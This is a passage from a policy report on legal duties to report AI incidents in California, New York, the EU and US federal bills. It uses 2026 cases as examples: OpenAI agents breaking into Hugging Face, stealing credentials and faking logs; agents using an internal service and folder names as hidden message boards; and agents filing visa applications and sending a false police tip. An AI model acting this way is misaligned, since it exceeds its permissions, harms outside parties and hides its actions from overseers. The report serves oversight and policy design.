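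Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, in a later order, asked for new definitions of critical safety incidents that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". This suggests he did not think the law's existing definitions clearly covered such incidents.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted on its own without a user's request. Wiener has a good case, because the bill did not require death or injury. But people could still have disputed whether the breach increased the risk of a much larger harm, as the bill's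 definition required.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a safety incident much as SB 1047 did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced much of its text with language modelled on SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than SB 53's, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

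New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July 2026. If it had been, mandatory reporting of the Hugging Face breach would have faced the same obstacles as in California, because the Act's amended definition also relies mainly on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state's shorter deadline would not have mattered if the breach fell outside that definition. Illinois's law would present the same obstacles to the extent that it uses California's categories.

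In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the RAISE Act's focus on the largest models. They argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it is used in are better guides to risk than the computing power used to train it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, or self-spreading program, that changed its strategy as it moved from device to device.

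The developer of an openly released model often can't see what happens on other people's computers, so a reporting duty on developers won't produce reports of a worm like this. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the chain of companies that supply and run AI systems. The accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell outside the state laws for reasons other than the computing threshold, since all three companies have very large models. The threshold could matter more as smaller models gain the same capabilities.

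### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for both of its duties. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
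- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's list. Serious property damage counts even when it is well below $1 billion, and a violation of rights can count even if no one is physically harmed. The words "directly or indirectly" also make it harder for a company to argue that its model was only one cause among several.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

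The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duties in Article 55 in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign.

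| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. It has less time to report a cyberattack than a death. A cyberattack may still be spreading, so a delay of a few days can affect how many other systems it reaches.

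Companies report incidents in stages, so they can file the first report before they understand everything. That report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the company has done or recommends. If the incident remains unresolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, with a root-cause analysis and any related patterns it has found, which can include near misses.

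Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or governments use to assess visa applications. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. It has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone may have died because of it, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation across several countries. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

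These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27 and delayed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers under Article 55.

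### Why the breach was reportable in the EU

The breach was not reportable under Article 73 because the act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun, and its high-risk categories do not include agents taking a cybersecurity test. Even Claude's work on visa applications would probably fall outside Article 73, because the act lists systems that help authorities decide on applications, and Claude was filling them in.

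GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The best basis for notification in the Code's text is its category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury. The incident fits this category well because OpenAI's agents had run commands on dozens of another company's servers and taken credentials. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25.

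The case under the act alone is weaker because its definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. A regulator could argue that stolen data and compromised servers amount to serious harm to property. If the data included personal information protected by EU law, the regulator could also rely on fundamental rights. OpenAI could contest either argument by pointing to the limited amount of data. OpenAI had accepted a more specific rule when it signed the Code.

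It is also uncertain how far Article 55 covers models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act mainly regulates what companies place on the EU market. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that the models behind the breach included GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model". The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, gives the AI Office a firmer basis for requiring a report than it would have if only an unreleased research model had been involved.

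OpenAI's notification does not prove that the law required one, because OpenAI could have reported as a precaution. The Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for failing to report, because its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, about three weeks after the breach. OpenAI also had other reasons to notify, including that Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

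If the state laws had also covered the breach, New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 23 and California's 15-day deadline August 4. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, before any of these deadlines. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI wrote to Australia after even California's 15-day deadline would have passed, if SB 53 had covered the intrusion.

GovAI points out that the EU duty also does not require an independent investigation after a company reports, or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. Hugging Face's other clients and OpenAI's competitors would have learned nothing from the notification itself.

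### Filings and enforcement so far

Incident reports in California are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether any developer has filed one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She noted that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had reached its danger thresholds. A lack of reports might mean that no qualifying incident happened, that nobody found one, or that a company failed to report one.

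The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was about a safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, describing how little the law requires of a company, which must adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not confirm an investigation.

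SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework even if no critical safety incident occurs, so this provision could matter for future accidents. The attorney general would have to show that the company had promised a particular safeguard and failed to provide it, which is difficult if the framework is vague.

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition under laws much older than SB 53. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

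The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). This is far less than SB 53's maximum, but the total could be large if a court counted each intrusion separately. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million for failing to report a serious incident.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint, which alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It allegedly withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has ruled on these allegations. But the dispute shows why the definition of an incident matters, because California is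 using subpoenas to seek a list that a wider reporting duty would have required OpenAI to start providing months earlier.

### Proposed changes in California

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a register and a system of state-approved verifiers. But the laws do not require a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

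The governor's order of September 18 asked for recommendations within two months, and his administration published them on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals for wider incident reporting, mandatory state safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

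The wider definition would help more than the shorter deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would speed up a report by at most 13 days, and most of the delay in 2026 came before developers had found the incidents.

A wider definition would also bring in more reports that someone will have to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies how to sort them as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the companies claim.

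Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Events in 2026 support their concern, since officials had little to check and the events that alarmed them fell outside the law's definition. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties give them practical knowledge but are also a reason to seek outside criticism of the approach.

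The November recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Until the law changes, California can receive voluntary reports of breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but its emergency office does not believe it can require them.

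## Federal reporting proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. Some general laws require companies to disclose accidents, but these laws mainly protect investors, consumers and people whose data a company exposes, so they don't cover most AI malfunctions.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident. As CNA explains, the rule applies only to incidents that are material to investors. The four days begin when the company decides that an incident is material, which can be long after staff discover it.

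This rule would have revealed little in 2026. OpenAI was a private company, and Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November, so neither had to comply when its agents broke into other companies' systems. Google's parent company did have to comply, but nothing suggests that Gemini's three break-ins affected the company's finances. The rule also defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that harms only someone else's.

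All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws do the same in fields such as health care and finance. These laws would not cover an AI agent's false tip to police, because it exposes nobody's data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its safety, and the Justice Department could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly let its agent commit a crime. But both agencies would first have to learn of the event.

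### Two bills in the House

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 25, before the Hugging Face breach. Moran called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead its six sponsors, three from each party.

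| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that the Commerce Department designates, based on what their models can do or other thresholds | Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Attempts to escape human control or gain unauthorized access; theft of model weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Unauthorized access to model weights; loss of control; some deception of the developer; catastrophic harm |
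| Deadline | 7 days; faster for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, on a schedule Commerce would set | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The Secretary of Commerce, who must tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours in urgent cases and 30 days in others | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |
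| Content | A detailed description, the date of discovery, known or suspected causes and security implications, with later updates | The date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use; regulations may add more |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on state reporting laws | No preemption | Preempts them |

Moran's bill has much wider triggers. A developer would have to report a model's attempts to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist being shut down, even if the attempts failed. Some triggers require no event. For example, a developer would have to report that a model could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or build a biological weapon.

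The bill also covers near misses in which only luck or outside intervention prevented the harm, if they would otherwise have posed a serious risk to public safety or national security. Philadelphia's spam filter was an outside intervention, but the false tip it stopped probably wouldn't count as a serious enough risk.

The bill's reporting trigger for attempts to escape control has no minimum severity. Read literally, it covers a model that tries to get around a blocked website and then stops. The Commerce Department could limit the number of reports through its regulations, which the bill requires to be clear and not unduly burdensome.

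The FRONTIER Act takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53, which counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. Under the federal bill, loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt, and so is unauthorized access to a model's weights. Deception is still reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

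But the bill does not define loss of control. Google could argue that it never lost control of Gemini, because the model stopped itself. In comments on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. It points to a similar problem with CIRCIA, the cyberattack reporting law, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

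If the bills had been in force and covered the models involved, they would probably have applied to the 2026 cases as follows.

| Case | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Probably reportable | Probably reportable, as a loss of control |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Probably reportable, as unauthorized access | Unclear, because "loss of control" has no definition |
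| Break-ins during Irregular's tests (Anthropic and Google) | Unclear, because of an exemption for tests | Unclear, for the same reason as the Medicare case |
| Visa applications and false police tip (Anthropic) | Doubtful, because the models used public websites | Doubtful |

Moran's bill exempts behavior that arises solely from a test designed to produce it, provided that the model is not in production use during the test and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. On the last condition, OpenAI could cite its finding that a model could be far less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the public ChatGPT's safeguards. But OpenAI would struggle to show that its test was designed to produce an escape onto the internet, since it had tried to prevent one. Anthropic would have a better argument, because Claude was told in the test to attack targets in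 what was supposed to be a simulation.

Moran's seven-day deadline starts when a developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, while the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

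This could have mattered in 2026, because a team at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' internet activity in late May. If that activity was a loss of control and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to file a report by early June, more than a month before its agents reached Hugging Face.

### Checking the reports

Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department subpoena documents and witnesses to check whether a developer had met its reporting duty, so officials could compare a report with the company's transcripts. In exchange, the bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty.

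The FRONTIER Act relies more on private auditors. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident, but only at those developers.

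The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. This would limit the kind of unexplained intervention that ARI says the administration already makes.

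Moran's bill is more flexible than the FRONTIER Act about which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so it could miss smaller models as they become more capable. However, its reporting duty and fines would apply to a well-funded developer with no revenue, which SB 53 cannot fine.

Neither bill requires developers to notify the people affected or to search their records for incidents. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring a search, because large developers would have to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. Federal regulations could set a minimum standard for identifying them.

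Moran's bill could easily overwhelm CAISI, the Commerce Department's main AI testing center, if it had to sort the reports. CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The UK's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million.

Neither bill has made much visible progress. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran's bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the other bill as referred to the same committee and the science committee, with no later action. Delo describes both as stalled. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

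A more modest bill, H.R. 9333, would have NIST set up a voluntary program and a national database for AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. It could help developers learn from one another, but companies could still keep accidents quiet.

### The White House's demand for reports

The Trump administration has told AI companies to report incidents without waiting for Congress. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, Jay Clayton and the other leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force also called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a summary of Axios reporting.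 The summary mentions no compliance monitoring or penalty for failing to report.

The demand appears to have no specific legal basis, and Delo points out that the task force is not a regulator. A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies.

The government has other ways to pressure a developer, such as investigating it or refusing to buy its products. On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will organize criminal and civil enforcement and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force's practical effect is not yet clear. A developer might report an accident to stay on good terms with these officials, but it would still need to know which events to report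 and how soon.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It did commission a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". If the task force's 120 days run from that meeting, they end on February 12, 2027.

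On November 4, Michael promised that the task force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". It is unclear whether the task force did. Such a summary could list developers' existing reporting duties, but it could not create new ones. Michael also made clear that he did not want Congress to take the lead, warning in The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply* that "535 legislators" might otherwise write a regulation that "could kill the industry".

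### Voluntary guidance on training and testing

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance that defines control incidents and sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents. The practices are mainly for work on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The guidance's definition of a control incident would cover some events that both bills might miss. An agent can cause such an incident by breaking either an explicit or an implicit limit. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a National Law Review article by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, lists unauthorized messages to outsiders and unauthorized payments among the guidance's examples. The visa applications and the police tip would therefore probably count as control incidents, although neither involved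 breaking into a system.

After an incident, developers should preserve the model's weights, versions saved during training, the test environment, network logs, and records of any actions the system blocked, as far as investigators need them. The logs should have timestamps, resist tampering, and be complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned. Agents should not be able to reach the logs or the monitors. The agents in the Hugging Face breach faked some of their logs.

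The guidance also asks developers to investigate why an agent acted without permission and which systems it compromised. They should check whether similar agents took part and whether the same controls failed elsewhere. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Anthropic used Claude to search Claude's own transcripts, so a model from another company could have provided a useful check.

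Before letting agents resume work, a developer should:

1. rebuild the affected systems from verified copies;
2. fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited;
3. confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown controls work;
4. check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it; and
5. record the decision and the remaining risk, after senior leaders have accepted that risk.

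OpenAI would not have met several of these conditions when it resumed testing on July 7, because staff did not understand the crash and some monitors were not running.

Restarting training is also dangerous because a careless response can reinforce the original behavior or make it harder to detect. If a developer penalizes only the escapes its monitors catch, for instance, the model may learn to escape in ways they miss. The guidance therefore recommends recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes.

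Developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. This goes further than either bill. Where appropriate, developers should tell the public as early as feasible. They should also voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and an NSA center.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticizes the guidance for focusing on developers, when about half of the known incidents reached an outside party. Its author is an executive at Mitiga, a security company that could benefit if more organizations prepared for such attacks, but his objection is reasonable. A developer can warn possible victims only after it has found the incident, so they also need their own logs that an agent can't alter.

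The guidance is voluntary and expressly not legal advice. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers still expect its practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. NIST is also considering adding a section on AI malfunctions to its general advice on incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

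The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state law on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting by AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so developers would have to report to both the federal government and the states.

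Supporters want uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", as one backer says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The three states' laws differ little so far, but from January 2027 a developer might have to report the same incident to offices in both California and New York by different deadlines. A single federal office could also compare incidents across the industry and work more easily with intelligence agencies.

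The federal definition would improve on California's by covering loss of control even when no one is injured. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules.

The case against preemption is that it would replace state laws already in force with an untested federal one. The FRONTIER Act does not delay preemption, so preemption would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system. Developers might therefore have nowhere in the United States to send a mandatory report for up to six months, or longer if the new office missed its deadline, as CISA has repeatedly done with its cyberattack rule.

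The bill would also displace state reporting rules for "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a much wider category than the four triggers for its own reporting requirement. California probably couldn't adopt the broader definition of an incident that Newsom's administration proposed in November, even for events that developers wouldn't have to report to the federal government.

The bill's wording could also lead to litigation. It would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's existing obligations are not new, though the sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI over public nuisance and unfair competition could probably continue.

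The state laws have not yet proved useful, however, since California's emergency office did not think SB 53 covered even the Hugging Face breach. California is now trying to correct such weaknesses, and losing the power to do so might hurt states more than losing the current laws.

Congress could avoid much of this conflict by delaying preemption until the federal system is working and by letting states require reports on events the federal law leaves out. A strong federal law could also spare developers duplicate reports while leaving California's law in place, because SB 53 gives them the option to comply with a federal standard instead.

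## What AI incident reports need to capture

Lawmakers must decide which events developers have to report, whether to the federal government or to California. A rule can require a report when an AI system has harmed someone, when an agent has crossed a limit its operator set, when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or when harm nearly happened. This choice matters more than the deadline, because developers never have to report an event the rule doesn't cover.

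| Trigger | What it covers | What it misses | A 2026 event it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Deaths, injuries and serious damage | Escapes that happen to do little damage | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May |
| Crossed control boundary | Escapes, break-ins and evasion of monitoring, whatever the damage | Harmful behavior within the operator's limits | The visa applications, if only explicit limits count |
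| Dangerous capability | A model that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, before anyone uses it that way | Accidents that need no special ability | Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip |
| Near miss | Events that chance or an outside defense stopped short of harm | Unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event | The open connection in Irregular's tests, before anyone ran an agent there |

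Harm is the easiest reporting trigger to check, since a death or a stolen database leaves evidence outside the AI company. But the amount of harm often depends on luck. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes agents in an unrelated research project that found six Hugging Face access tokens online on May 26. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and run a small relay program there, apparently without doing damage. In July, other agents also started with exposed Hugging Face credentials and got into Hugging Face's servers. A harm trigger would separate these events, even though agents used strangers' credentials in both.

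Federal thinking on whether an AI incident must involve harm changed during 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposed a working definition of an "AI-induced" incident that required harm. Its examples included reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developer did not intend. Much reward hacking happens during tests and harms nobody, so the definition would have excluded many cases of it. The October guidance on control incidents does not require harm.

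A control boundary suits agents better because a developer can tell from its own records when an agent crossed it. But a developer that sets few limits will have few crossings to report. A law would therefore need default limits for every developer, such as a ban on agents using outsiders' systems without permission or altering their own logs.

### The dispute over near misses

In *AI Incidents*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a legal requirement to report near misses, such as a self-driving car failing to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the intersection. They argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, and that it can reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep reporting voluntary for hazards (unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event).

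The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It warns that broad legal reporting triggers would bury the important reports and could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety and security but gives no examples. A fault in a contractor's test, like Irregular's open connection, doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

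The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable, because one fault could produce thousands of near misses if every test run with an open connection counted as one. But a single summary could cover them all, as it can for repeated malfunctions of a medical device. GovAI's September 2026 recommendations support mandatory reporting of near misses and call for coverage of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

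Incident reports need to cover training, partly because a failure there can affect what a model learns. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get online by breaking into Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on Artifactory asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and replied, using the service as a message board.

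OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the July breach while this message board was available. In July, agents running on that model found a new way to leave one another messages, by writing them into folder names. OpenAI does not say that the model learned this in training, but anyone testing the model would have wanted to know about the earlier board.

### A rule with two tiers

Suppose a law gave developers 72 hours to notify an agency once they had reason to suspect that:

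- an agent had entered or acted on an outsider's system without permission;
- an agent had taken administrator control of the developer's own systems, altered logs or resisted shutdown;
- someone had suffered serious harm; or
- a control incident had used the same route as an earlier one.

All other control incidents and near misses would go into a summary, due two weeks after each quarter ended. It would give the number of each kind, the share of records the company had searched, and a short account of anything new. Applied to OpenAI's warnings, the rule would have produced these deadlines:

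| Staff noticed | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents had used a message board and reached the internet without permission | Around May 29 |
| June 27 | Agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the internal network | June 30, as a repeat |
| July 5 | Someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | July 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI's agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | July 23 |

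Without the provision on repeats, the company could have waited to report the June 27 event until the quarterly summary on July 14, the day after the breach ended. The earliest deadlines apply only if a team's knowledge counts as the company's. A notice would have helped only if someone at the agency had read it and acted on it.

The first notice should be short. The Forum points out that reports will be unreliable if the law requires a full analysis of causes by a tight deadline. Within 72 hours, a developer can usually say when the event happened, which systems it affected and whether the agents are still running.

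Designers of a reporting system must decide more than its trigger and deadline. Wei and Heim identify seven design dimensions, and the last column applies them to the two-tier rule.

| Dimension | Options | A choice for the two-tier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Accountability for urgent notices, learning for summaries |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, other outsiders, companies, employees and governments | Developers and their testing contractors must report to one agency, and victims may |
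| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any type, if an AI agent was the source |
| How far the risk materialized | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Near misses and harm events, with hazards and situations voluntary |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for both tiers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | The agency knows the company's name but can withhold it from the summaries it publishes |
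| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of technical lessons, with audits after grave events |

A "situation" here is a hazard that has become exposed to the outside world. Wei and Heim also distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders. The July breach was both a safety and a security incident. If a form accepts only one type, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reports could go to different offices, where nobody would compare them.

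### From general AI reports to agent reports

Dixon and Frase also propose a standard set of fields. A report would state:

- whether the event was an incident or a near miss;
- the type of harm, what contributed to it and how severe it was;
- technical information about the system;
- the context, including existing safeguards;
- who was involved or affected; and
- the response and the ethical impact.

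Severity includes whether the harm is reversible, how long it lasted and how many people were exposed to it. The types of harm follow seven categories from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies: physical, environmental, economic, reputational and psychological harm, and harm to the public interest or to rights.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, and the model and its task. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws and still collect comparable information.

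Both frameworks are broad enough to cover a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device, but they are less useful for escaped agents because so many of their fields describe harm. Dixon and Frase would also take technical information from documents such as model cards, which developers usually write when they release a model. The research model in the July breach was never meant for release, so it may not have had a model card.

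*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts instead from what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behavior. It looks for causes in the agent's design and training, in its task and surroundings, and in errors it made while observing, understanding, deciding or acting. For example, a missing file is part of the surroundings, while the agent's choice to attack Artifactory is an error in deciding. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the agent's logs and information about its tools, which incident databases built from news stories rarely contain.

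An ordinary cybersecurity report identifies the systems attacked, the method and the data taken. A report on an AI agent should add:

- the exact model version, so that investigators can replay the event;
- the stage of use, such as training, testing or public release;
- the instructions, including anything the agent was told about its surroundings;
- the tools and permissions it had, and those it actually used;
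- the number of agents and how they communicated;
- which safeguards were running and which the developer had switched off;
- how the developer detected the event; and
- any gaps or alterations in the logs.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains why incident reports need separate entries for the permissions an agent has and the ones it uses. An agent's designers decide how much it may do alone, but it chooses its actions while running. OpenAI gave its agents access to Artifactory to install software, and they used the same access to send messages. The paper is mainly about agents that an attacker has compromised, but it says its description of an agent could also be used for accidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

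### Keeping the evidence and identifying the agent

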